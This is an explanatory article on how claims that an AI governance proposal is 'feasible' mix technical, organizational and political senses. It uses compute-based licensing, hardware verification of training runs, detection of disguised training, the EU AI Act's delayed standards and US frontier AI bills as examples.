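# Technical, organizational and political feasibility in arguments about AI governance

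## What people mean when they call an AI governance proposal feasible

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, treaties and company policies through which governments and firms guide the development and use of artificial intelligence. Supporters and opponents of a proposed measure often argue about whether it is feasible. "Feasible" may mean that engineers can build the device or make the measurement the proposal relies on, that some institution could run the scheme day to day, or that governments and firms would agree to it. A proposal can be feasible in one of these senses but not in another.

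### A licence for large training runs

One example is a rule that requires a licence for any large AI training run. In training, a developer produces a model, the core of a system such as ChatGPT, by using huge quantities of data to adjust billions of internal numbers. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* recounts that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Congress in 2023 for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities".

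One question about feasibility is whether anyone can tell which training runs are large. Most proposals set the threshold in compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have made anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations a "frontier developer". A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and the compute threshold is a rough proxy for capability.

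A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the length of the run in seconds, and the share of capacity the developer manages to use. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of Falcon in their 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Falcon, then one of the best openly available models, was trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days. An A100 has a rated peak of 312 trillion operations per second, so the run can't have exceeded about 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly 160 times below the 10^26 threshold. Reaching that threshold in 60 days would take about 62,000 A100s running at full capacity. Developers can easily report this figure honestly, but catching one that doesn't is a much harder engineering problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)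 describes compute as easier to detect, withhold and count than model capabilities or training data, but finds that existing policy instruments assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it.

To process the licences, an agency would need staff to write the eligibility criteria, examine applications and defend refusals in court. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), estimates that establishing a dedicated agency and standards for testing models before release would take months, if not years. The agency would also need legal authority. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines model licensing under US law. It concludes that the First Amendment may give model algorithms or outputs some protection without ruling out regulation, and that administrative law imposes its own requirements.

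Calling an AI governance proposal feasible can mean that a legislature would pass it and that firms would obey it. In early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious frontier AI bills and had passed none of them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that one of these, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would create a full licensing regime. It would require approval before a developer releases a model, which is a different rule from requiring approval before training. They add that the act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. So an executive branch may practise something close to licensing while it remains uncertain whether a licensing statute will pass.

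Technical, organizational and political feasibility each need separate evidence. Calculations about chips don't show whether a proposal could win a Senate majority, and winning one wouldn't supply the qualified examiners needed to carry the proposal out.

### Three definitions

- *Technical feasibility* is whether engineers can build a mechanism to a stated standard, against a stated adversary, by a stated date. The mechanism is the device, procedure or rule by which a proposal is meant to work, such as a chip registry or an inspection.
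- *Organizational feasibility* is whether identifiable institutions could run the mechanism with the staff, money, legal powers and procedures they have or could get.
- *Political feasibility* is whether the governments and firms whose consent the proposal depends on would adopt it and keep to it.

Some authors use "institutional" to mean organizational. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) do so in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, which sets political feasibility aside to focus on design and enforcement.

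Legal powers involve both organizational and political feasibility. Whether an agency has the authority to refuse a licence is an organizational question, but if it lacks that authority, only a legislature can grant it, and whether the legislature would do so is a political question. Asking both questions and recording both answers is more sensible than arguing about which category the law belongs in.

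The definition of political feasibility includes keeping to a proposal as well as adopting it. A law that passes but that firms then ignore has failed politically, even if every form and database is in order.

### The blanks in a feasibility claim

Whether AI licensing is feasible depends on what is to be done, by whom, by when, to what standard and on what assumptions, just as whether a person is tall enough depends on what for. Speakers usually leave these details unstated and trust listeners to assume the same ones.

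Here is one sentence: "Licensing large training runs is feasible." Fill it in like this:

> Within three years of a law that funds the work, the US Commerce Department could review a licence application for every declared training run above 10^26 operations on US soil.

That is probably true. The runs are enormous and few firms can afford them, and the developers have declared them. Now fill the same sentence in differently:

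> From now until 2035, governments could stop anyone in the world from training a model as capable as today's best without a licence.

It is almost certainly false that a regulator could watch every training run worldwide. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability keeps falling. Training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and they put the cost of training Falcon below $1 million. Once enough people can afford a run, no regulator can watch them all. Someone who denies this worldwide claim is not contradicting someone who asserts the Commerce Department version, though a headline could easily present them as opponents.

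The same essay's judgment of feasibility changes with the details of the proposal. Its title calls licensing infeasible, on the grounds that malicious actors would ignore the requirement. The essay then says OpenAI's narrower idea of licensing only models above a compute threshold is "perhaps" more feasible, though enforcing it against those unwilling to comply would still take extraordinary government powers. Its cost figures are strong evidence against policing a fixed level of ability forever, but weaker evidence against licensing the largest runs in a given year, because those remain expensive even as older models get cheap.

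A claim that a proposal is feasible should specify carefully what is to be done, since proposals with the same name can differ substantially. A *version* is one exact specification of a proposal. For example, licensing before training and licensing before release are two versions. Some proposals differ even more than these. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin objects that people use the apparent feasibility of regulating how AI is used to make regulating its development seem more credible.

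Claims that a proposal is feasible depend heavily on assumptions, which often get little attention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a range of verification methods, which are ways for one party to gain confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules, for instance by inspecting a data centre. All the ratings assume political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the paper calls its assumptions very optimistic. A high rating therefore indicates *conditional feasibility*, meaning that the method could work if governments strongly wanted it. Anyone who quotes the rating without that condition is making a different claim, which the paper does not support.

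Even a fully specified claim may not have a yes-or-no answer. *The Prediction of Political Feasibility* (Dror, 1969), written for the RAND Corporation, treated political feasibility partly as an actor's ability to get policies adopted and carried out, partly as a probability for each policy option, and partly as a range of options that changes with time. On that view, "Congress won't pass it" means something like "Congress has a one in ten chance of passing this version before 2029", which is much easier to check and to revise after an election.

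### Equivocation

Equivocation is a change in a word's meaning between the premise of an argument and its conclusion. It is easy to commit with "feasible":

1. A licence rule for large training runs is feasible.
2. If a rule is feasible, governments can have it in force within a few years.
3. So governments can have a licence rule for large training runs in force within a few years.

The argument is valid if "feasible" means the same thing throughout, but the two premises are believable under different meanings of the word. Line 1 sounds right to someone who has just seen the arithmetic on chips, so "feasible" there means technically feasible. Line 2 sounds right only if "feasible" also requires an agency able to run the rule and a legislature willing to pass it.

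If "feasible" keeps the same meaning in both lines, at least one line is false or unsupported. If it means technically feasible, line 2 is false, because legislatures often fail to pass workable rules. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, treats "Will the proposal become law?" as a separate question, on the ground that adoption depends on public concern and industry cost, not technical merit. If "feasible" means feasible in all three senses, line 2 becomes plausible, but line 1 needs evidence about agencies, senators and firms that nobody has offered.

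A *slide* is a step like this one, from evidence that a proposal is feasible or infeasible in one sense to the conclusion that it is so in another. Slides can be pessimistic too. Someone observes that Congress has rejected licensing, calls licensing infeasible, and concludes that engineers are wasting their time on ways to measure compute. The conclusion of a slide may still be true. Congress might well pass the rule, and the engineers might well be wasting their time, but these arguments are no reason to think so without the missing premise.

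Mistaking one kind of gap for another wastes money and time, because each kind has its own remedy. An engineering gap requires research, an organizational gap requires staff, budgets, procedures and legal powers, and a political gap requires persuasion, bargaining or a redesign that requires less of the parties who object. For example, if licensing is stuck because no agency employs people who can judge an application, another year of chip research won't fix the problem.

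The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" shows that these remedies are separate in practice. In it, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026). The statement requests support for an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Such tools would address engineering and organizational gaps, but a government could grant the whole request and still decide not to slow AI development.

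### Feasible, effective, desirable

A proposal can be feasible in all three senses and still accomplish little. The training licence may be an example, because developers can also improve a system after training by spending more compute at inference, the stage at which a finished model answers questions and carries out tasks. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute governance covers training thoroughly but inference only slightly. An agency might license every large training run in the country, on time and within budget, and still miss a growing share of the capability it was meant to monitor. That would be a failure of *effectiveness*, in which the rule works as specified but does not reduce the harm it targets.

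Whether a problem makes a proposal infeasible or only less effective depends on what the proposal is supposed to achieve. Secret training runs limit the effectiveness of a licensing rule that is meant only to review declared runs, but they make the rule infeasible if it is meant to prevent all unlicensed runs. Critics who say a rule "can't work" may mean either, so their opponents need to know which aim they have in mind.

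*Desirability* is a separate question about whether carrying out the proposal would be good, all things considered. Stanford HAI warns that licensing could burden smaller developers, impede useful safety research and concentrate the market among a handful of rich companies. These concerns don't affect whether a licensing scheme could run. People may also think a bill is good but unlikely to succeed, as the title of Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* illustrates.

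People mix feasibility with desirability most often when they argue about stopping or slowing AI. A *pause* halts frontier development for a time; in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization, asked for six months without training models larger than GPT-4. *Pacing* slows development without halting it. Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic and opposes a pause, asks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. The essay's sequel, as quoted in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The same sentence gives as reasons that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that building it safely is possible. The last two are reasons to think a pause undesirable. The first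 bears on feasibility only with a further premise, for example that those states would refuse to join a pause, or that nobody could verify that they had joined. Lifland, who favours a pause followed by negotiations with China, disagrees that a pause is undesirable and thinks the way to learn China's answer is to negotiate.

### Where the distinction comes from

Policy analysts were separating these questions decades before anyone proposed licensing AI models. Arnold Meltsner's article "Political Feasibility and Policy Analysis" (1972) set out a procedure for assessing political feasibility by identifying the actors, their motives, beliefs and resources, and the arena in which they will meet. Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, defined a proposal as feasible in general if it satisfies all relevant constraints. Majone complained that analysts could point to the constraints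 behind a technical or economic verdict but used "political feasibility" far more loosely, often confusing it with political cost or opportunity. Majone's remedy was to name the constraint, which might be a shortage of political resources, a limit on how a policy may distribute its costs and benefits, or a rule of the institutional framework. Philosophers have since developed their own accounts, some of which treat feasibility as a matter of probability.

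The political scientist John Kingdon's account of how issues reach a government's agenda separates technical questions from political ones. Specialists work out solutions and test their technical feasibility in a "policy stream". Elections, public mood and the balance of power make up a separate "politics stream", and the problems people want solved make up a third. Major change becomes likely when the streams meet, which they do only briefly. A proposal can therefore be finished years before a political opening arrives, or not be ready until the opening has passed.

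Mark Moore, a scholar of public management at Harvard, gives organizational capacity its own place in his "strategic triangle." Moore and Khagram present the triangle as three questions for the head of an organization, who must ask what public value it seeks to produce, what sources of legitimacy and support will authorize it, and what operational capabilities it will rely on or have to develop. ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, teaches the same scheme as a set of tests for public managers. Value corresponds to desirability, support to political feasibility, and operational capability to organizational feasibility. The triangle includes technical feasibility under operational capability, which is reasonable for a manager whose tools already exist, but many AI governance proposals rely on tools that nobody has yet built.

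## Technical feasibility: whether the mechanism can be engineered

A claim of technical feasibility should name a standard, an adversary and a date. People often leave out all three, and then "technically feasible" can cover claims of very different strength. Take a detector that would tell a regulator whether a chip is training a model. Calling it feasible could mean any of these:

- *It is possible in principle.* No law of nature or mathematics rules it out.
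- *A prototype exists.* Someone has built one and it has worked, perhaps on a single chip in a laboratory.
- *It works among cooperative users.* It gives the right answer in ordinary data centres whose operators aren't trying to fool it.
- *It works against a determined adversary.* It still gives the right answer when the operator has money, skill and a reason to hide.

Evidence for a weaker claim on this list does not establish a stronger one. A detector that works among cooperative users is enough for a cloud company planning its electricity use, but a treaty between rivals needs one that works against an adversary.

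Experts sometimes claim only that some version of a mechanism can be built, and are open about that limit. FlexHEG is a proposal to seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does. In the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), its proponents are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but add that it will take more research to learn whether it can be made good enough. Their claim may well be true, but it doesn't specify which variant is feasible, so it is of little use to a negotiator who has to write a particular one into a treaty.

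### Twenty mechanisms and four tiers

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing compute. The ratings adapt technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe how far a technology has come from basic idea (1) to proven system (9). Ansari collected proposals from the 2022 to 2026 compute governance literature and from engineering work on hardware security and chip supply chains, then merged those that overlapped. Seven of the mechanisms monitor what chips are doing, six let one party check another's claims, and seven restrict or punish.

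| Tier | Readiness level | State of the technology | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Inspecting a data centre in person |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering, but no fundamental research | A registry of AI chips |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype | A meter on the chip that counts its operations |
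| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to building it | A cryptographic lock that opens only when several governments approve a training run |

Where sources disagreed about a mechanism, Ansari took the more cautious view. The ratings are still one author's reading of published work, made without an expert panel, and secret work at chip firms or intelligence agencies could be further along.

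Ansari's main finding is that a government regulating companies on its own soil can start with existing tools, such as cloud providers' billing records, while a treaty with many members needs tools that work without trust, which are mostly the least mature. Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of treaty verification. Four of them require R&D: on-chip meters, proofs of how a developer trained a model, FlexHEG-style checks and hardware off-switches. The other two are physical inspection, which is deployable now, and control of the chipmaking supply chain, which is already partly in force. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely more on inspectors and supply chains than on new chip technology, but this doesn't show that treaty verification as a whole is technically infeasible.

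A readiness level also measures how mature a technology is, not how well it resists cheating. A widely sold product can still fail against an owner who wants to defeat it. Ansari deals with this by giving some mechanisms two ratings and by sorting adversaries into companies, well-funded groups outside government, and states.

### Workload classification

Workload classification, one of the mechanisms with two ratings, means inferring what kind of job a chip is running from outward signs such as power draw and memory use, without reading the code. It is nearly essential for a regulator who restricts training but permits inference. Energy use helps distinguish the two. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, estimate that training uses about three times as much energy as inference to process the same amount of text.

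Ansari rates classification as currently deployable in cooperative settings, on the evidence that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The figure is good evidence about a related task, identifying which neural network a job is using. Ansari took it from *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, which took it from Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream*. Weiss and colleagues used 3,430 labelled deep learning jobs from one MIT supercomputer. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, had made that dataset by running ten families of neural network and labelling the results. The classifier did not have to distinguish training from inference or from a weather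 simulation, and nobody was disguising their jobs.

*Governing Through the Cloud* treated the number more cautiously than its later readers did. It warns that researchers who run the jobs themselves get tidier data than real customers would produce, that real data centres have more varied hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. For example, suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs in a month, 100 of them undeclared training, and the classifier gets 5% of each group wrong. It flags 95 of the 100 but also 495 of the other 9,900, so about five in six of the flagged jobs are false positives.

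In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classification against deliberate evasion. By June, Rahman and Tajdari had done so. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, 421 of them disguised, and improved the disguises and the detector in turn over five rounds. The detector was right 98.2% of the time overall, but only 43–87% of the time on the hardest disguised jobs, which were of kinds new to the detector. Both results hold only if the operator cannot falsify the chip's own readings, and guaranteeing that requires secure hardware that is still unfinished. Feasibility is again conditional, in this case on further engineering rather than political will.

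Two later studies measure power from outside the chip instead of relying on its own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one chip and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Their improved detector caught at least 99% of training under three of four disguises. It caught 48–88% under the fourth, and at least 98% once they added a rule aimed at it. That last figure deserves less weight than the others, because success against a known disguise is weak evidence that the detector would catch a new one.

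Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, moved the meter out to the whole site, where a regulator could more realistically install it. In simulations, they caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator hid nothing. The best disguise they found concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but the method caught at least 87% of disguised runs over a full day. Feasibility claims should state the period used to judge detection, one reason being that the same meter can do poorly on five-minute readings and rather well over a day.

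Prototypes for classification therefore exist, and they work well at small scale when users cooperate. The results against adversaries are encouraging but incomplete. The largest physical machine in these three studies had eight chips, while developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips.

### On-chip metering

A meter on the chip would count the operations it performs, so that a compute threshold could be based on the chip's count instead of the developer's own report. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, not to withstand a hostile owner. The extra circuitry looks small. Ansari describes a published design with 10,000 security blocks of under 40,000 transistors each, which adds up to at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the chip's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that the blocks would need to be larger once designers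 add protection against physical attack, and in April 2026 still placed metering in the tier of mechanisms without working prototypes.

The paper estimates that development by leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years, and that metered chips would then need about 4 more years to become widespread enough to matter. The development figure comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Ansari credits the 4-year figure for spread to the same report.

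CNAS was estimating how long it would take to secure on-chip governance mechanisms in general, not metering specifically. It considered protection against tampering the main technical challenge, and it assumed "involved technical effort" from leading firms. The estimated time therefore starts when those firms commit their engineers. The lack of a secure meter by mid-2025, 18 months after the January 2024 report, doesn't refute the estimate unless the firms had been trying to build one.

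### What "technically infeasible" can mean

Calling a mechanism technically infeasible is as ambiguous as calling it feasible. It can mean that the mechanism is impossible in principle, that nobody has built it yet, that it costs too much, or that it falls short of a perfect standard. The same mechanism can be infeasible in some of these senses but not in others. One example is a proof that a developer kept to agreed rules during a training run, which an outsider could check without seeing the developer's code or data.

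Such a proof appears to be possible in principle. A cryptographic tool called a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a computation was done correctly while keeping the inputs secret. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, accepts that software of this kind could in theory verify some claims about AI development with no new hardware. Recalling every copy of a model that the public has already downloaded is much more likely to be impossible.

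"Not yet built" describes the proof well. *Governing Through the Cloud* rated detailed checks on a customer's workload "currently not possible" without looking at the customer's code or data, but added in the same entry that new techniques could change this. Two years later, Ansari placed proofs of training in the R&D tier. Such verdicts need dates because they can go out of date quickly. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) wrote that reporting large training runs was "not technically impossible" but that no method existed to verify whether someone was training a large model. That was a fair description in 2024, but anyone who repeats it now has to address the 2026 detectors.

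The proof is also too expensive, at least when done only in software. IFP calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI, despite steady progress. That claim should be supported by a price and a budget to compare it with. A version that moved part of the work into special hardware would need its own estimate.

Ansari reports that current proof schemes rest on rules of thumb and that nobody has yet shown them to be secure. This makes them infeasible for anyone who requires a mathematical guarantee, which Ansari considers the wrong standard for governance hardware in general. Ansari argues instead for *tamper-evident* devices, which an owner may be able to break into but not without leaving traces that an inspector can find. CNAS also thinks tamper evidence could be enough where occasional inspections are possible.

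That argument is sound for rules that work by deterrence, but how much imperfection is acceptable depends on how much harm a single failure would do. Catching 87% of hidden runs in a day may be enough for a treaty meant to deter cheating. If one hidden run could be catastrophic, though, missing 13% is a serious defect, and critics are reasonable to object to it.

### Whether cost and time belong here

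Technical feasibility has to include some limits on the resources a mechanism uses, because engineers always design within such limits. Rahman and Tajdari describe an earlier monitoring method that adds 1,200–5,300% to a job's running time, so a one-day job would take between 13 and 54 days. It would be strange to call that a working monitor for a busy data centre and treat the slowdown as a purely political problem.

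"Too expensive" often means that somebody doesn't want to pay, and engineers have no special knowledge of that. It makes sense to treat the size of the bill as a technical question, willingness to pay it as a political one, and whether the responsible agency's budget would cover it as an organizational one. A technical claim should then specify the acceptable cost or loss of performance, for instance "with a slowdown of no more than 2%", but many don't. Ansari leaves out economic costs such as added chip area and manufacturing complexity, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists cost, effects on operations and lead time among the questions still open. *Trusted Chips*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, criticizes talk of "trusted" chips for skipping over whether the cost of a technical solution matters at all.

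Mechanisms also make cheating more expensive. In small-scale training, Kimpson and colleagues found that the best disguise against a power meter required 93–267% more compute for the same result. If that held at scale, a $100 million training run would cost $193–367 million to run in disguise. This increase is one technical measure of how well the meter works, but it doesn't show whether a government would pay that much to get ahead of a rival.

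Technical feasibility includes timing, because a mechanism that arrives too late is no use. Hardware rules depend on the small number of firms that can make advanced chips, because a government can oblige those firms to build in a meter. Ansari estimates that this leverage could disappear by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. On the same paper's figures, a metering programme begun in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Even the slowest programme would be in time on the optimistic view, but only the fastest would be on the pessimistic one. Both sets of dates are rough guesses, so they support starting early more than they support any particular date.

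### Operators and adopters

Even if a mechanism can be engineered, that does not settle who would run it or who would accept it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, explicitly covers only technical feasibility and does not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty frictions. Ansari's ratings have the same scope, except that the entry on disabling chips remotely has a separate political rating.

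The outside power probe has an organizational requirement that its accuracy figures don't measure. Gargiulo and Kulp note that an auditor would need physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. Somebody would have to employ people to do the monitoring, and a law or treaty would have to give them access.

Physical inspection is an even clearer case. It gets the top technical rating because people can inspect a data centre without any new technology. But it also needs enough trained inspectors to visit every site that matters, and governments willing to open their most valuable computing facilities to foreign inspectors.

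## Organizational feasibility: whether institutions could operate it

Whether an agency could inspect a data centre depends on six things:

- *Legal authority.* Inspectors need a right to enter the building, and their agency needs the power to act on what they find.
- *Staff and expertise.* Inspectors must be able to tell a hidden training run from ordinary work. People with that skill can usually earn more at the companies they would inspect.
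- *Money.* The agency has to pay for salaries, travel and secure computers every year, not just in the first.
- *Procedures and standards.* Someone has to write down what counts as a violation, in enough detail that two inspectors with the same evidence would usually agree.
- *Coordination.* Another agency may hold the records of who bought the chips, and may be unwilling or legally unable to share them.
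- *Access.* A right of entry achieves little if the operator chooses which machines the inspectors see.

Money, skilled staff and written standards can rarely substitute for one another. A larger budget can raise salaries, but it can't produce experienced inspectors by next month, and good inspectors can't apply a standard that nobody has written. The earliest date at which a scheme could work therefore tends to depend on whichever of these takes longest to put in place. Institutions also need staff well before enforcement begins. Reuel and colleagues argue that governing institutions need technical experts to set priorities and turn them into concrete policies, as well as to enforce those policies.

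Organizational problems are those that would still keep a governance mechanism from working next year even if engineers had finished it and every legislator had voted for it.

### Why people overlook it

Arguments about AI governance often treat every obstacle as either technical or political, probably in part because of how experts divide the work. Guha and colleagues complain that computer scientists propose technical solutions that may be illegal, while lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible. Neither group specializes in organizational problems, such as recruiting examiners or getting two agencies to share a database.

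Organizational problems are easy to mistake for technical or political ones. A missing test procedure looks like unfinished science, but sometimes the science exists and a committee hasn't agreed on the text. An unfilled post looks like a lack of political will, which is partly right, because agencies get their budgets and powers from politicians. But even with political will, building a working institution takes time, and people who call something "only a matter of political will" seldom estimate how much.

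### Seventy agreements in Oakland

The best-known study of this problem is about a hangar and terminal in Oakland, California, which the US Economic Development Administration funded in the 1960s to create permanent jobs for minority workers. *The EDA in Oakland* recounts that the money was available, local leaders seemed to be in favour and there was little open conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened on the ground.

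Pressman and Wildavsky (1984), in *Implementation*, first published in 1973, attributed the failure to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". They counted 70 clearances, points at which some participant had to agree before the project could continue. If each clearance independently has the same probability *p* of success, the probability that all 70 succeed is *p*^70.

| Chance of success at each clearance | Chance that all 70 succeed |
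|---|---|
| 99% | 49% |
| 95% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.06% |

On these assumptions, a programme will probably fail even if nobody opposes it and each participant is 95% likely to agree. Counting supporters is therefore a poor way to judge whether a programme could run.

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that the model was too pessimistic. As Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, notes, Bowen dropped the assumption that the clearances are independent. Bowen also pointed to tactics that real administrators use, and some simple sums show how much they can help:

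- Persistence means asking again after a refusal. If each attempt has a 90% chance, the chance of at least one success in two attempts is 1 − 0.1², or 99%. The chance of getting through all 70 rises from 0.06% to 49%.
- Packaging means settling several clearances in one decision. If ten decisions replace the 70, and each has a 95% chance, the overall chance is 60% instead of 3%.
- A bandwagon forms when early agreement makes later agreement more likely. Suppose the first ten clearances have a 95% chance each, and once they succeed the other 60 have a 99.9% chance each. The overall chance is then 56%.
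- Policy reduction means attempting less. Halving the number of clearances to 35, still at 95% each, raises the chance from 3% to 17%.

Alexander went further, finding no empirical basis for the probabilities in the original model and arguing that it fits only one special case of how programmes are carried out. The 3% figure is therefore not a sound estimate of the chance that an AI agency would succeed. The calculation is still useful as a warning about long chains of approvals, and Bowen's reply identifies what a designer can change about them.

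The calculations don't include the time that repeated attempts take. An agency that succeeds on its third attempt may have missed the date by which the scheme had to work.

### Europe's late standards

The European Union's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. It imposes duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies are supposed to be able to follow *harmonised standards*, technical documents that spell out what the duties involve. A system that meets these standards is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, each company has to interpret the duties itself, and the regulator may disagree.

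According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing on the law's timetable, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to produce harmonised standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request, though the Commission had originally allowed 23 months for the whole set. The rest were still in development.

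Lawmakers responded by postponing the duties. The original act would have applied in full by August 2027. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems in a list of sensitive uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. In the regulation, lawmakers acknowledged that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. They blamed the late standards and delays in setting up national governance and the arrangements for assessing whether systems conform.

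The missed deadlines look mostly like an organizational failure. The EU had already passed the law by then, and writing a quality management standard doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. Some of the remaining standards may be harder to write, since experts disagree about how to measure properties such as fairness.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues instead that the act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that amending it only gave the EU more time. If so, finishing the standards won't fix the main problem. The two explanations are compatible, though, since the standards bodies were late and a less demanding law might have given them less to write.

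The claim that Europe could have its high-risk rules fully working by August 2027 has proved false. Whether it can do so by August 2028 is still uncertain and depends on standards bodies that have missed two deadlines. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It instead points companies to a code of practice, which doesn't give them the presumption of compliance that following standards would.

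### Four kinds of rule and what they demand of government

The most systematic treatment of this question for the United States is a 2024 article by Guha and colleagues. They define institutional feasibility as the executive branch's capacity to develop and effectively implement regulation. This definition suits the federal rules they studied, though organizational feasibility also covers private auditors, standards bodies and treaty inspectors. Guha and colleagues found a different main obstacle for each of four common proposals.

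| Proposal | What it requires | Institutional obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers reveal information about their systems | Agencies need the expertise to identify the relevant information and verify it |
| Registration | Developers enter themselves or their models in a register | The volume of entries, evasion, and coordination between agencies |
| Licensing | Developers need permission to build or operate a system | Supervising licence holders and enforcing the rules |
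| Auditing | Someone examines a system against set criteria | Keeping the auditors independent |

Disclosure demands more of an agency than it seems to. Companies do the writing, but an agency that can't check what they submit can do little more than store it. Guha and colleagues found no agency with the position or resources to conduct audits. Outside auditors could do this instead, but it is hard to ensure that they are independent and accurate.

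Their recommendations don't match the four proposals one to one. They advise policymakers to begin by collecting information about emerging risks, for example through *adverse event reporting*, in which companies tell the government about harmful incidents. They want the government to explore ways to oversee third-party audits, and they advise against creating a new "superagency" for AI. They also warn against leaving difficult choices between values to private bodies on the assumption that those bodies can turn them into neutral technical rules. More generally, they advise thinking about compliance while designing a rule, because institutional limits affect which design is best. This is sound advice, and it means that a verdict of "organizationally infeasible" is often a reason to redesign a proposal instead of dropping it.

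Since then, disclosure has made clear progress. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is in force with its own definitions and penalties. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) considers transparency reports the part of a federal regime that is most ready to build, because companies and regulators already have templates. California is still working out how to apply its law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

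Checking what companies disclose is still a problem. Khan observes that under the federal disclosure rules OpenAI has proposed, a company would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to redact. Khan suggests that companies file a confidential, unredacted copy with a regulator, so that the regulator can check whether the public version is complete.

Incident reporting has also gained support. OpenAI's proposal and a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan both include it. But a reporting requirement may be easier to pass than to carry out. In 2022, Congress required critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents, and according to Khan, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Until officials decide which incidents count, companies can't know what to report, and the agency may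 receive thousands of trivial reports or almost none.

### A federal regime that is mostly unbuilt

Much of OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law on frontier AI depends on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and certify private organizations to assess developers. It would also work out how to measure *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of AI.

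Khan examined what each provision of the proposal would need in order to work and concluded that most of what the regime requires "has yet to be built". There are no agreed methods for measuring recursive self-improvement or the risk that people lose control of an AI system, and the certified assessors don't exist either. The proposal leaves "severe risk" undefined, though its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all use the term.

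One of these gaps, the lack of a way to measure loss of control, is largely technical, and administrative skill wouldn't fill it. Defining a legal term and setting up a certification scheme are organizational jobs that governments have done in other fields. Khan's finding is therefore good evidence that the full regime couldn't operate soon, but it doesn't show that every part has to wait. Khan also names whistleblower protection as one of the easiest parts to legislate, since existing statutes offer models.

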